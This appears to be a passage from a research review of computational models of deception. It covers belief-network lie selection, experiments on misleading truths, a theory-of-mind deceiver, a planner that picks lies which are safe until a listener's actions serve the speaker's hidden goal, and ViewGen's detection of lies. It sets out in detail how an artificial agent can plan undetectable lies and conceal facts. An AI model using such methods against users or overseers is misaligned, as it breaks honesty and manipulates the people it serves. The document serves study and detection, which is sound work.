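| Message | Listener's belief in the message beforehand | Belief in rain if the listener accepts it | Impact on belief in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It rained" | 0.30 | 1.00 | +0.70 |
| "The ground is wet" | 0.34 | 0.79 | +0.49 |
| "The ground is dry" | 0.66 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

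The direct lie has the largest impact, but only if the listener accepts it. If a rejected message has no effect, the remark about the ground is the better choice whenever the listener is less than about 70% as likely to accept the direct lie as the remark. This is because the remark's impact, 0.49, is 70% of the direct lie's, 0.70.

None of these calculations depends on whether the ground is wet. The remark is true but misleading if a neighbour has just hosed the pavement, and a lie in support of another falsehood if the pavement is dry. Its impact is the same in both cases because impact depends only on the listener's beliefs. The model can therefore plan lies and misleading truths in the same way, which the first planners could not do. The speaker still has to decide how much weight to give to avoiding lies and to avoiding getting caught.

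A speaker can also work against a belief that the listener already holds. In Christian's description, Mouth of Truth picks statements for how well they undermine the listener's relevant beliefs, make the listener doubt itself or lead it to deduce something false. Suppose it did rain, the listener has seen the wet ground, and the speaker wants the listener to believe it didn't rain. The speaker could say that a neighbour hosed the pavement, which doesn't deny the rain. If hosing always wets the ground and has nothing to do with the weather, the wet ground is no longer evidence of rain, and the listener's belief in rain falls from 0.79 back to 0.30.

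To choose an effective lie, the speaker needs to ascribe the right network to the listener. If the listener knows that a sprinkler often runs in the morning, it might put P(wet ground | no rain) at 0.6 rather than 0.1. Hearing that the ground is wet would then raise its belief in rain only to 0.39, so the lie would have little effect.

### What the listener needs before it will believe

So far we have assumed that the listener accepts the message, but a speaker can't count on that. De Rosis and colleagues argue that the speaker has to consider the listener's criteria for believing a message when planning what to say. They discuss content plausibility, source informativity and information safety.

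A message's content plausibility, which a plausibility check measures, limits what a deceiver can do with that message. By the definition of conditional probability, P(rain | message) can never be more than P(rain) divided by P(message). If the listener already gives the message a probability of 0.9, accepting it can raise a belief of 0.30 to at most 0.33. A message that would change the listener's beliefs a lot is therefore harder to believe. "The ground is wet" works well in the example because the listener has no strong view about the ground and thinks wet ground is closely connected with rain.

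Source informativity is presumably about whether the speaker is in a position to know. Someone who has just come in from the street is a good source on whether the pavement is wet but a worse one on whether it rained at four in the morning, which gives a deceiver another reason to talk about the pavement.

From the deceiver's side, information safety means keeping some distance from the deception. Christian describes "safe" methods of doing this. The speaker can claim to be uncertain about something it knows, which is very hard to disprove because the lie is about the speaker's own mind. It can also say afterwards that the information came from an unreliable source, which makes an exposed lie look like an honest mistake.

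A speaker that chooses the safest lies may be less credible. A listener that thinks about how liars behave should put more trust in claims it could easily check, since a liar would tend to avoid them. A deceiver facing that listener may have to take risks to seem honest. The three criteria are still useful guides for choosing a lie, and this report later considers how far they protect a listener whose opponent knows them too.

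De Rosis and colleagues applied their model to a simplified version of Alan Turing's imitation game. The game's rules require one player to deceive, though people usually remember it as a test of intelligence. In the 1950 original, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator get it wrong. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place.

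Turing's imitation game suits a belief network. Turing noted that the woman gains nothing by insisting that she is the woman, because the man can say the same. In his sample exchange, the interrogator asks about the length of the man's hair, and the man describes a woman's haircut. He asserts evidence and leaves the interrogator to draw the conclusion, much as the speaker did with the wet ground. After building the simulator, de Rosis and colleagues ran an evaluation study. They say it supported their method but also led them to revise part of it.

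Later systems still planned against a model of the listener but replaced the probabilities. The belief network assumes that the listener revises its beliefs according to probability theory, which people often don't do. Clark (2011), in *Mendacity and deception*, describes a "lying machine" that constructs sophisms, arguments that persuade without being sound. It exploits fallacies that people are known to commit, and Sarkadi and colleagues report that it did well in psychological studies. Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, model persuasion as an exchange of arguments that can defeat one another. Their deceiver predicts what its opponent knows and uses that prediction to decide which of its own knowledge to hide.

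### Misleading a suspicious listener

In the rain example, the listener treats "the ground is wet" as a fact about the ground and never wonders why the speaker mentioned it. *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) studied how people choose their messages when they think the listener might wonder why they chose them.

In an initial survey, 96 psychology students at the University of Leuven imagined themselves in situations where the truth would be awkward. In one, a man comes home from Las Vegas after winning $2,000 at poker and losing $4,500 at other games. His wife, who knows he used to have a gambling problem, asks whether he gambled. The students told the full truth in 37% of their responses and misled with a true statement, such as "I won $2000 playing Poker", in another 37%. They said something uninformative in 15%, such as that a lot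 of people were gambling, and lied in only 10%.

Ransom and colleagues suggest that people with a secret avoid uninformative remarks because they look evasive. If a man who has lost money answers his wife's question by asking where they should go for dinner, she will guess that he lost it. A misleading truth arouses less suspicion because it answers the question, but it also gives her real information that she might use to work out the rest.

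To study this trade-off, they had 120 undergraduates play a pirate who has to give an explorer a hint about buried treasure. Both see four maps, each showing a different region where the treasure might lie, and only the pirate knows which map is genuine. The pirate can't lie, so every location in the hint really does contain treasure. On each trial the participants chose from these hints:

- a helpful hint, which ruled out all three false maps
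- an uninformative hint, which ruled out none of them
- a misleading hint, which looked very much like one of the false maps but in some trials also ruled out one or two of the four

People chose the misleading hint less often when it ruled out more maps. The uninformative hint was the most popular overall, unlike in the survey. Ransom and colleagues point out that ruling out even one map in four reveals a lot. It probably also matters that an uninformative hint is normal in a game, while suddenly bringing up dinner is not a normal way to answer a spouse.

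The experiment also varied how much reason the explorer had to be suspicious. Participants learned that the hint would come from a random member of a crew of six, and that the explorer knew how many of the six were deceivers. That number ranged from one to five and made no detectable difference to participants' choices. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate or from an opponent. The 76 participants included in the analysis chose the misleading hint far more often when the explorer expected a teammate. People evidently can take suspicion into account, but they may not bother to infer it from the make-up of a crew. The explorer was imaginary in both experiments, so the results show only what speakers expect to work.

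Ransom and colleagues also give a mathematical model of the choice. A speaker that knows the genuine map h picks hint x with a probability proportional to

(P(listener believes h after hearing x))^α

where α stands for the speaker's goal. A speaker with a positive α wants the listener to find the truth, one with a negative α wants to hide it, and one with α = 0 picks at random. Some invented numbers show how this works with a trusting listener:

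| Hint | Listener's belief in the genuine map | Chance that a helpful speaker (α = 1) picks it | Chance that a deceptive speaker (α = −1) picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.00 | 77% | 4% |
| Uninformative | 0.25 | 19% | 16% |
| Misleading | 0.05 | 4% | 80% |

If the listener is wary enough that the misleading hint leaves its belief in the genuine map at 0.30, the deceptive speaker picks that hint only 40% of the time and the uninformative one 48% of the time.

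The listener in the full model doesn't know α, so it updates its beliefs about the maps and the speaker's goal together. A trusting listener assumes the speaker is either helpful or careless. When a hint seems to point clearly at one map, this listener infers that the speaker chose it with care and gives it more weight, which a deceiver can exploit. A listener that is certain the speaker is hostile isn't misled this way, and the speaker does better to give it an uninformative hint. The model reproduces the direction of both experimental effects, although Ransom and colleagues compared only the general pattern and left a closer analysis for later.

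### A deceiver that estimates its chances

A speaker that isn't sure whether the listener trusts it can also give up on deception and tell the truth. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) built a program that decides whether to do this. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to others.

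In the car-sale example, a buyer asks a dealer whether a BMW is safe. The dealer believes that the car is unsafe and that nobody should buy it, but wants the buyer to conclude that it should buy the car. The dealer also believes that the buyer will want the car if it thinks the car is safe. It simulates the buyer's reasoning for each possible answer. The simulated buyer concludes that it should buy only if the dealer says "safe", so that lie would work on a buyer that believed it.

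Before telling the lie, the dealer estimates its chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the buyer's trust in the dealer, the dealer's skill at reading that trust, and the dealer's confidence in its model of what the buyer believes. A reckless speaker lies if the product is at least 0.25, while a cautious speaker requires at least 0.75 and otherwise tells the truth. Similarly, a credulous listener believes an answer if its trust is at least 0.25, while a sceptical one requires at least 0.75. A listener whose trust is below its threshold believes the opposite of what it hears.

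Sarkadi and colleagues work through the car sale and, in abstract symbols, another run that turns out quite differently. Put in terms of the car, the two go like this:

| | Reckless speaker, sceptical listener | Cautious speaker, sceptical listener |
|---|---|---|
| Listener's trust | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Speaker's skill at reading trust | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Speaker's confidence in its model | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Estimated chance of success | 0.51 | 0.26 |
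| What the speaker says | "Safe" (a lie) | "Unsafe" (the truth) |
| What the listener then believes | The car is safe | The car is safe |

The cautious speaker decides that a lie is too risky and tells the truth. The sceptical listener assumes that this is a lie and decides that the car is safe, so the speaker gets the sale it wanted. Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception" and consider it their most significant result, because it means that being sceptical can harm the listener. It isn't deception under the definition used here, since the speaker expected its answer to lead the listener to the truth.

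The finding depends heavily on the rule that a distrustful listener believes the opposite of what it hears. If trust is the probability that an answer is true, a sceptical listener that puts this probability at 0.7 will still conclude that the answer is false, even though it considers the answer more likely to be true. A listener that withheld judgement when its trust was low would not be harmed in the cautious speaker's case, because it would not know whether the car was safe and could ask a mechanic. The model therefore makes a good case against automatic disbelief, but it doesn't show that doubt is dangerous.

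The estimate of success is also rough. It multiplies trust, skill and confidence, which makes the cautious speaker very cautious. When all three are 0.9, the product is 0.73, and the speaker still won't lie. The speaker also doesn't consider how much it would gain from the sale or lose by getting caught, which PRACMA's utilities would at least allow. Sarkadi and colleagues leave measuring trust, skill and confidence to other work, and they evaluate the model by listing its possible outcomes rather than by testing it on people.

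A speaker that foresaw how a sceptic would react could deliberately deceive the sceptic by telling the truth. Natasha suspected Sergei of this in the joke about the secret weapon. Sarkadi and colleagues point out that their speaker can't plan this kind of deception, because doing so would require a deeper level of nested belief than they gave it.

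## How does a planner find lies that make the listener act as the deceiver wants?

PRACMA and Mouth of Truth choose messages for their effect on what a listener believes, but neither program predicts what the listener will do afterwards. Deceivers often care about a belief only because of the action it leads to. To plan this kind of deception, a speaker has to start from the action it wants and find beliefs that would make the listener choose that action.

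### Lying to get help

*Deceiving in GOLEM* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis, 1998) discusses agents that deceive others to get their help. In the GOLEM system, agents move and stack blocks in a blocks world, a toy setting from planning research. In Christian's example, Eve wants to build one large tower and Adam wants to build two smaller ones. Eve can tell Adam the truth about her abilities or lie about them, and whether he then helps her depends on his attitude towards her.

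Suppose Eve could move a block herself but tells Adam that she can't. Adam moves it for her if he helps anyone who can't manage alone, but the lie probably fails if he helps only when it suits his own plans.

Each agent has a personality, a set of standing attitudes towards handing over tasks and helping with other agents' tasks. Personality also affects when an agent lies. A lazy agent might lie to avoid work it could do, while a pragmatic one might lie only when it can't win otherwise. Two agents with the same blocks, abilities and goals can therefore behave differently.

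Falcone and Firozabadi (1999), in *The challenge of trust*, list the kinds of deception that GOLEM allows. Because each agent sees only part of the world, an agent can deceive another about the blocks as well as about itself. It can lie, bluff through its behavior, or withhold a crucial fact. The list also includes accidental deception, which happens when an agent doesn't foresee all the effects of its actions. This isn't deception as defined here, because it is unintended. GOLEM's agents deceive only because their plans conflict or their social goals do, as when Eve wants help that Adam would rather not give.

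Christian objects that GOLEM does not use a model of the listener's goals and beliefs to shape its lies, and takes no extra steps to make sure they work. This may be a little harsh, since Falcone, who helped build GOLEM, reports with Firozabadi that its deceivers must have an image of the other agent's mind and reason about its abilities, personality, goals and plans. Both accounts could be right if Eve uses her image of Adam to predict whether he will help, but not to work out which false belief about the blocks would lead him to do something useful to her.

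### Planning somebody else's plan

Christian's deception planner tries to find lies that will make the listener act as the speaker wants. The speaker has an ulterior goal, a state of affairs that it wants the listener to bring about without knowing that the speaker wants it. The speaker gives advice about the state of the world, some of it false, but never asks for anything, and the listener makes its own plan.

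In Christian's opening example, Danielle's car has broken down, and she is walking to a gas station to phone for help. A passer-by tells her that the station's phone is out of order, but that she can use the one in his house nearby. He is a serial killer, and his ulterior goal is to get her into the house. He doesn't care whether she ever reaches a tow truck, but until she is inside, she has to believe that she will.

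The planner needs a detailed model of the listener:

| Part of the model | What it contains | For Danielle |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | What the listener is trying to achieve | A tow for the car |
| Operators | The actions it can take | Walking and phoning |
| Knowledge set K | Facts it is certain of, so it won't believe lies about them | Where she is now |
| Belief set B | Facts it believes until somebody tells it otherwise | The station's phone works |
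| Plan metric | How it ranks plans | Fewer steps are better |
| Observation rules | What it will notice, and when | She sees what is around her |

If a fact is in neither set, the listener has no view about it and will believe what the speaker says. Danielle, for example, has no view about whether the stranger's house has a phone. Christian uses "knowledge" to mean only what the speaker can't talk the listener out of.

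In the formal model, everything in K and B is true. The listener starts out ignorant of some things but wrong about nothing, so any false belief it plans with comes from the speaker. If F is the set of facts that the speaker asserts and N is the set that it denies, the listener plans from this picture of the world:

(K ∪ B ∪ F) − N

The listener adds whatever the speaker asserts to its beliefs and removes whatever the speaker denies. Danielle now believes there is a working phone in the house and no longer believes there is one at the station. The speaker tells her one truth, that there is a phone in the house, but in Christian's encoding that phone doesn't work.

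The speaker looks for a candidate plan, one that would achieve the listener's goals if the speaker's statements were true and would achieve the speaker's ulterior goals along the way. If there are several ulterior goals, they must all be true at the same moment. The plan can't contain a step that serves only the speaker, because the listener would have no reason to take it. The fox, for example, needed the rooster to leave the tree, so he invited him to breakfast, which included leaving it. Christian's deceiver searches through the plans that the listener might make, whereas Gregory Taylor's would pick a type of deception from a list.

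The search uses an existing planning program called LPG, which works backwards from the goals in the usual way. At each stage it scores the different actions that would meet an outstanding condition and keeps the plan with the lowest score, apart from an occasional random choice that helps it out of dead ends. Leaving out the weights on each part, Christian's version of the score is:

score = 1 + cost of unmet conditions + cost of clashes between actions + cost of reaching the ulterior goals + cost of keeping lies hidden

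Christian added the last two costs. To estimate the cost of reaching an ulterior goal, the planner counts the actions in the shortest chain from one that achieves the ulterior goal to one that meets a condition the listener's plan still needs. Each action in the chain must make the next one possible.

Suppose there are three ways to reach the listener's goal. Route A takes five actions, and the third achieves the ulterior goal. Route B takes ten, and the last achieves it. Route C takes a single action that has nothing to do with it. When the planner considers the last action of each route, its rough estimates are:

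| Route | Actions needed | Cost of reaching the ulterior goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| C | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

The planner starts building route A. An undeceived listener would take route C, so the speaker also needs a lie that makes C look impossible. Christian concedes that in a slightly different example, the planner would choose a route twice as long as necessary because its two aims conflict.

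An infinite cost means the listener has no reason of its own to do what the speaker wants. In the example below, the speaker wants the listener to carry a key. No action in that world requires a key, so no lie about the rooms could give the listener a reason to pick it up. The deception is possible only because the listener already wants the key.

### When is it safe to tell a lie?

Before each step, the listener in this model looks around and compares what it sees with what the speaker told it. It stops if it sees that a statement is false or finds that the next action is impossible. Christian assumes that a listener that catches the speaker in any lie, even an irrelevant one, will no longer trust anything the speaker said.

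The speaker may therefore tell a lie only if the listener can't discover that it is false until the ulterior goals are met. It may not matter if the listener finds out one second later. Danielle catches the killer in a lie when she picks up the phone in the house and hears nothing, but by then she is already inside.

To apply this constraint, the planner turns observation rules into what Christian calls lie preconditions. An observation rule has a trigger and an effect. For example, being in a room might trigger the observation of everything in the room and every door out of it. For each possible lie, the planner collects all the rules that would expose it and requires all of their triggers to stay false until the ulterior goals are met. With that rule, and another under which the listener always sees where it is and what it is carrying, some lie preconditions look like this:

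| Subject of the lie | What would expose the lie | Lie precondition |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener is carrying | It always sees this | None would be enough, so the speaker can't tell this lie |
| Whether the key is in room B | Being in room B | The listener is not in room B |
| Whether a door joins two rooms | Being in either room | The listener is in neither room |

A rule's trigger can have several parts, and the speaker needs only one of them to be false. If the trigger has three parts, at least one is false in seven of the eight possible combinations. A lie that two such rules could expose is safe in 7 × 7 = 49 combinations. The planner can also rely on different parts being false at different times. To hide what is in a box, it might keep the listener out of the room at first and have the box closed by the time the listener comes in.

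These requirements can change the plan as well as the choice of lies. If the current plan would expose a lie too early, the plan's score goes up by the estimated number of extra steps needed to prevent that. The planner may then choose steps that keep the listener away from the evidence, if those steps also serve the listener's own goals.

### The rooms and the key

Christian traces one complete run of the program in a small building. The start room leads to room A, which leads to room B, which leads to the goal room. A side room's only door opens into room A. The key is in room A. The listener wants to be in the goal room with the key, and the speaker wants the listener to be in the side room with the key.

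The listener has correct beliefs about all the real doors but doesn't know where the key is. It will accept new information about the doors unless it can see for itself.

The planner starts with the last step of the listener's journey and considers entering the goal room from each of the other four rooms. Entering from the side room scores 7.50. The other three options score 9.62 each because they don't take the listener where the speaker wants it. There is no door between the side room and the goal room, so this step will need a lie.

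Next, the planner has to get the listener into the side room. Coming from room A scores 3.20, well below the alternatives, because the door from room A is real. Coming from room B would require a second imaginary door, and the listener would stop before reaching the side room when it couldn't find that door. The planner then adds the step from the start room to room A, and the lie that a door joins the side room to the goal room. Finally, it adds taking the key, which the listener must do in room A before moving on.

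This is the complete candidate plan:

| Step | What the listener does | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks from the start room to room A | The key is here, as the speaker said |
| 2 | Takes the key | Nothing new |
| 3 | Walks into the side room | There is no door to the goal room |
| 4 | Plans to walk into the goal room | This step never happens |

The listener discovers the lie at step 3, just as the speaker gets what it wants. If the listener entered the side room before getting the key, it would see too early that the door was missing and stop.

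The speaker has more to do, because the listener already knows it can reach its goal honestly by taking the key and going through room B. That route also takes four steps, so the listener has no reason to prefer the side room. Christian calls the honest route a competing plan, meaning one that is at least as good by the listener's metric but doesn't give the speaker what it wants.

The program finds competing plans by running an ordinary planner on the beliefs the listener would have after hearing the speaker's statements. It then looks for a belief that the competing plan relies on and that the speaker can safely deny. The speaker can't deny that there is a door between rooms A and B, because the listener will see it from room A, but it can deny the one between room B and the goal room, because the listener won't visit either room before reaching the side room. This second lie makes the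 detour the shortest route the listener believes exists.

In the end the speaker tells the listener three new things: that the key is in room A, that there is a way from the side room to the goal room, and that there is no way from room B to the goal room. The first is true, and the listener couldn't plan to pick up the key without it, so the speaker can use the listener only by helping it a little.

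The example also contains an inconsistency that a coherence check could catch. The program stores each direction of a door as a separate fact. The speaker denies that room B leads to the goal room but doesn't change the listener's belief that the goal room leads to room B. If every door works both ways, the denial and that belief can't both be true. The listener doesn't notice because it can't make deductions. For the same reason, a listener that heard the key was in room B and then saw it in room A wouldn't conclude that the speaker had lied.

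The speaker could remove the contradiction by also denying the other direction of the door, which the program's output lists as safe to deny. A listener that was better at deduction would catch this particular set of lies, but a planner with the same deduction rules could look for a set that the listener wouldn't catch.

### Shorter plans and things left unsaid

A competing plan can also be better than the candidate, and Christian gives a small abstract example of this. The candidate plan takes two steps. One competing plan takes a single step, and the speaker blocks it by denying the one special condition that it needs. Another takes two steps and depends on two such conditions, BINIT1 and BINIT2. The listener will observe BINIT2 after the first step of the candidate plan, too early for a lie about it to be safe, so the speaker has to deny BINIT1. (The text explains this correctly but then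 names BINIT2 in the final list of statements, which must be a slip.)

The speaker can rule out some competing plans without lying. The listener can plan only with facts that it knows, believes or has just heard, so the speaker says no more than the candidate plan requires. If the building had a shortcut that the listener didn't know about, the speaker could just not mention it. This is concealment by the definition used here, since the listener would want to know about the shortcut. Christian's program can conceal facts this way without a special rule, but its output, like that of Cohen and Perrault's planner, doesn't show whether an omission was deliberate.

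The more the listener knows, the harder it is to find lies that work, because each extra fact in K can support a competing plan that the speaker can't block by lying about that fact. Christian notes that a listener with enough knowledge would be impossible to mislead. If the program finds a competing plan it can't block, it has to repair the candidate plan or look for a new one.

The search for competing plans can also miss some. In the key example, the program found the route through room B in 0.01 seconds. After blocking that route, it looked for another plan until it reached its search limit, then reported success. Christian assumes that the listener always finds the shortest plan, but the speaker's planner gives up that guarantee to run faster. A listener might therefore find a shortcut that the speaker overlooked. Christian accepts this risk because human deceivers take it too.

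### What the planner takes for granted

The most important assumption is that someone has already decided what the listener will believe. The planner receives K and B as inputs and assumes that the speaker can make the listener believe or disbelieve anything that isn't in K or immediately visible. Christian suggests that Mouth of Truth might provide ways to make the chosen lies convincing, but nobody had connected the two programs.

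In another paper at the 1998 workshop, Falcone and Firozabadi summarise an analysis by Firozabadi and Jones, in which a deceiver doesn't believe P, sends a message, and thinks that the listener will treat the message as sufficient evidence for P. If the listener doesn't, the deception fails. Christian's planner assumes that the listener will accept every statement it is free to make.

The planner also considers the facts one at a time. Danielle might believe a stranger who says the station's phone is broken, and she might believe another who says there is a phone in his house. Hearing both from the same man, on an empty road, ought to worry her more than either would alone. The planner can't represent this added suspicion, so it treats a fifth lie as no worse for the speaker than the first, as long as the listener won't observe too early that the lie is false.

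The plan metric also leaves out danger, which matters to Danielle. Christian points out that she might prefer any plan that doesn't rely on a stranger. But the thesis always measures plans by length, and walking to a stranger's house is as short a plan as walking to a gas station. A more realistic Danielle would consider the danger, so the killer would have to make the alternatives look worse or himself look safer.

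Most importantly, the listener has no model of the speaker, so it can't consider why the speaker is telling it these things. Christian mentions lie detection as a possible extension and notes that it would require such a model. In the key example, the listener would originally have gone through room B once it found the key, but after the conversation it plans to go through the side room. A listener that compared the two plans could at least consider who would benefit from the change, although an honest warning about a blocked door would cause the same change.

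The listener in the model treats the speaker's statements as settled when it makes its plan, and notices only what it happens to pass. The lie preconditions protect the speaker from this kind of accidental discovery. But a listener could also test what it hears. From room A, one step into room B would show it the door to the goal room. Since the speaker is lying, that step is on the real route and adds nothing to the journey. If the speaker had been honest, checking and coming back would have added two steps. Against a listener that might check, the speaker would need lies that were safe off the planned route as well as on it, and in a building this small there may not be any.

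Christian suggests several ways to extend the program. Motivation rules would let new beliefs give the listener new goals, so the speaker could create goals as well as exploit existing ones, similar to Gregory Taylor's "better goal" type. The speaker might also lie about the effects of actions, or act before it speaks. For example, it could poison a cup and then hand it to a listener who was about to serve a king.

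There is little evidence about how well the planner works. Christian says that it succeeds in "a significant number of cases" but gives no count, and adds that it shouldn't be expected to solve every problem because deception planning is NP-hard (no known method solves all problems of this kind quickly). He leaves verification to future work and explains why it would be difficult. There was no population of agents to deceive. Standard planning problems would need ulterior goals, observation rules and sets of beliefs, and whoever added them would largely determine how often deception was possible. A set of lies that works on the simulated listener also might not convince a person.

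Christian proposes testing the planner on randomly generated problems that vary, for example, how much the listener knows and how many competing plans there are. Christian also suggests comparing the planner's lies with those that people invent for the same situation, or asking people to judge whether its lies would work.

Ward and Hexmoor ran experiments on a related question in *Deception as a Means for Power among Collaborative Agents*. They measured how much damage a message does when the agent that receives it revises its beliefs and plans, and used this measure to study how deceptive agents affect other agents' decisions and performance. A similar experiment could show how much harm the planner's lies do once a listener accepts them, but a different one would be needed to show how often a listener with some reason to be suspicious would accept them.

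## How can a listener tell a lie from a mistake or an indirect remark?

Christian's listener has no model of the speaker, so it can't detect remarks that the speaker probably doesn't believe. ViewGen, a program that Afzal Ballim and Yorick Wilks originally developed, keeps such a model. It records the beliefs it attributes to other agents and compares each new remark with them. In *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts* (1996), Lee and Wilks added goals and intentions to the program. A year later they used it to distinguish between lies, honest mistakes, and remarks that the speaker doesn't mean literally, such as ironic ones.

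### Filling in what other agents believe

ViewGen stores beliefs in nested environments. The outermost environment holds ViewGen's own beliefs, grouped by topic. If one of the topics is a person, such as John, it can contain an environment for John's beliefs, which can itself contain one for what John thinks Mary believes. According to Wilks, Barnden and Wang in *Your Metaphor or Mine*, the program normally stores only those of John's beliefs that are worth reporting, often because they conflict with its own, such as a belief that the Earth is flat.

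ViewGen works out an agent's unrecorded beliefs by ascription when it needs them. Its default rule is to assume that the agent shares its own beliefs unless it has evidence to the contrary. For example, ViewGen believes the Earth is round, so it assumes that Mary does too. It does not ascribe this belief to John because it has a record that he thinks the Earth is flat.

Under the stereotypical rule, ViewGen ascribes to an agent the attitudes typical of its class. If it believes that John is a doctor, it assumes he knows that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and that he wants to cure his patients. Contrary evidence blocks these ascriptions too. ViewGen never ascribes goals by the default rule, because people's goals differ and change much more than their beliefs about the world. It gets them from stereotypes or by working out which plan an agent's actions belong to.

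The default rule gives wrong answers for some beliefs, which Wilks and colleagues list as technical expertise, knowledge about oneself, and secrets. For example, a person knows how many fillings they have but wouldn't expect anyone except their dentist to know. ViewGen therefore has a separate mechanism for beliefs that only certain people are likely to hold.

The rule can also help a deceiver. A buyer that thinks the van's engine is sound will assume by default that the dealer thinks so too. A dealer that keeps quiet about the crack benefits from this assumption.

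ViewGen builds deeply nested beliefs only when it needs them. Lee and Wilks report that in an earlier study of recorded dialogues, Lee found no exchange that needed more than two levels. They still wanted the program to handle deeper nesting for unusual uses of language, and irony needs four levels.

### Understanding a claim without believing it

In ViewGen, an "inform" act has two preconditions and no list of effects. The preconditions are that the speaker believes P, written bel(S, P), and wants the listener to believe P, written goal(S, bel(L, P)). A listener that hears the act ascribes both preconditions to the speaker unless something blocks them, and the speaker assumes that the listener has done so. After the dealer says that the engine is sound, the buyer therefore believes that the dealer believes it, or bel(L, bel(S, P)). The dealer believes that the buyer believes this, or bel(S,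 bel(L, bel(S, P))), which is the three-level belief that a successful lie needs.

The buyer doesn't yet believe anything new about the engine. To do that it has to perform a separate mental act, which Lee and Wilks call accepting a belief. The act has three preconditions:

- the listener believes that the speaker believes P
- the listener does not already believe ¬P
- the listener believes that the speaker is trustworthy

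Cohen and Perrault's CONVINCE had only the first of these. The other two let ViewGen reject a claim that conflicts with its own beliefs or comes from a source it doesn't trust.

The rule's weakness is that the listener must already have decided whether the speaker is trustworthy. The later version requires a reliable source and gives an expert in the subject as an example. But expertise shows only that a speaker is likely to know the truth. The dealer knows more about this van than anyone, so it would count as a reliable source on the engine even if it were lying.

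### "Mark isn't here"

Suppose David tells ViewGen, "Mark isn't here," but ViewGen believes Mark is here. ViewGen tries to ascribe to David the belief that Mark isn't here and the desire that ViewGen believe it. How ViewGen interprets the remark depends on what it already thought David believed.

If ViewGen already ascribes to David the belief that Mark is here, that contrary evidence stops it from ascribing bel(David, P). It can still ascribe to David the goal of making ViewGen believe P. Because David seems to want ViewGen to believe something he doesn't believe himself, ViewGen classifies the remark as deception. It then applies an extra rule, which ascribes to David the goal of making ViewGen believe he is sincere: goal(David, bel(L, bel(David, P))). ViewGen can then search for a plan in which the lie succeeds and achieves some further goal that David might have.

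If ViewGen already thought that David believes Mark is out, both ascriptions succeed and the remark is an honest mistake. ViewGen doesn't accept P, because it believes the opposite, but it still takes David to be sincere.

If ViewGen has no idea what David believed, it can't tell which of these has happened. The remark might not be meant literally, either. And if it has no view about Mark in the first place, it has no reason to stop and ask:

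| What ViewGen believes beforehand | Does it conclude that David believes P? | Does it accept P? | How it reads the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark is here, and David thinks so too | No | No | A lie |
| Mark is here, but David thinks he is out | Yes | No | A mistake |
| Mark is here; no view about what David thinks | It can't tell | No | A lie, a mistake or an indirect remark |
| No view about Mark or about what David thinks | Yes | Yes, if it thinks David is trustworthy | True |

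A listener who asks a question because they don't know the answer is usually in the position described in the last row, and has no reason to doubt a lie.

In the first row, only ViewGen's belief about David blocks the ascription. ViewGen could therefore be wrong about where Mark is and still be right that David lied, as with Sartre's prisoner. But its belief about David could be out of date if, for example, David thought Mark was here until he saw him leave a minute ago. A person would consider this before accusing David of lying, but the rule lets the old belief override the new remark.

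The result in the third row also depends on what ViewGen has assumed about David. If ViewGen had just been planning to ask David to fetch Mark, it might have assumed by default that David shares its belief that Mark is here. The same remark would then look like a lie, although the only evidence against David would be an assumption ViewGen made for planning. The two rules don't treat such an assumption as weaker than a belief David has expressed.

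### When a lie could not have worked

The three-way test is more useful for recognising irony than for catching liars. Suppose ViewGen tells Simon, "I just deleted the subdirectory," and Simon replies, "David will be happy." ViewGen thinks Simon believes that deleting the subdirectory will make David unhappy. Let P now be "David will be happy". ViewGen can reason as follows:

1. Simon has just heard about the deletion, so he believes that it happened.
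2. He also believes that it will make David unhappy, so he believes ¬P. This blocks the ascription of bel(Simon, P) and rules out a mistake.
3. Simon presumably expects ViewGen to know how David feels about the subdirectory, and so to realise that David will be unhappy.
4. Simon presumably also expects ViewGen to assume that he realises this too. In symbols, bel(L, bel(Simon, bel(L, bel(Simon, ¬P)))).

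Step 4 rules out a lie. A liar who asserts P has to expect that the listener won't notice his disbelief. A speaker who thinks the listener already knows he disbelieves P can't expect this, so he must be doing something else. Cohen and Levesque (1990) make a related point about the sentence "I lie to you that p", which is self-defeating.

To work out what Simon means, ViewGen looks for a plan that connects his remark to a goal he could plausibly have. It finds that he may want it to believe that David is unhappy. This is the opposite of the goal ViewGen would normally ascribe to someone who said "David will be happy", so it drops the literal reading and treats the remark as ironic.

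ViewGen would reach a different conclusion if one of its beliefs changed. Suppose it thinks Simon believes that ViewGen knows nothing about David's attachment to the subdirectory. Step 3 then fails, and Simon could expect to be believed. The remark now looks like a lie, perhaps told so that ViewGen won't restore the files, even though Simon's words and his opinion about David are the same as before.

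The argument assumes that a speaker who asserts something false is trying either to be believed or to communicate something else. A guilty witness who expects nobody to believe their denial is doing neither, and isn't being ironic.

A bigger problem is that ViewGen can reach steps 3 and 4 by default ascription. In the "Mark isn't here" example, if ViewGen thinks David believes Mark is here, then by default David would assume that ViewGen also believes it, and that ViewGen assumes he does. If ViewGen followed this chain mechanically, it would conclude that David couldn't have expected to fool it, and would mistake the lie for irony.

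To avoid this, ViewGen needs evidence that breaks the chain, such as knowledge that David thinks ViewGen has only just arrived and hasn't seen Mark. The exception for secrets would also help, since a buyer that knows the dealer regards the crack as a secret has no reason to think the dealer expects the buyer to know about it. If ViewGen can't find anything David could mean by an ironic "Mark isn't here", that would also count against the ironic reading.

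Even when the test works, it shows only that the speaker is not lying about P. Simon might know that David asked for the subdirectory to be deleted, and use irony to trick ViewGen into restoring it. He would be deceiving ViewGen through what he implied. ViewGen would not detect this because its record of what Simon believes about David is wrong.

### True answers that take a detour

Some indirect remarks are true. Suppose someone whose cakes have burnt is asked, "Have you checked the cakes in the oven?" and replies, "I was watching the water boiling in the pan." The reply may be sincere, in which case there is no false belief for ViewGen to detect.

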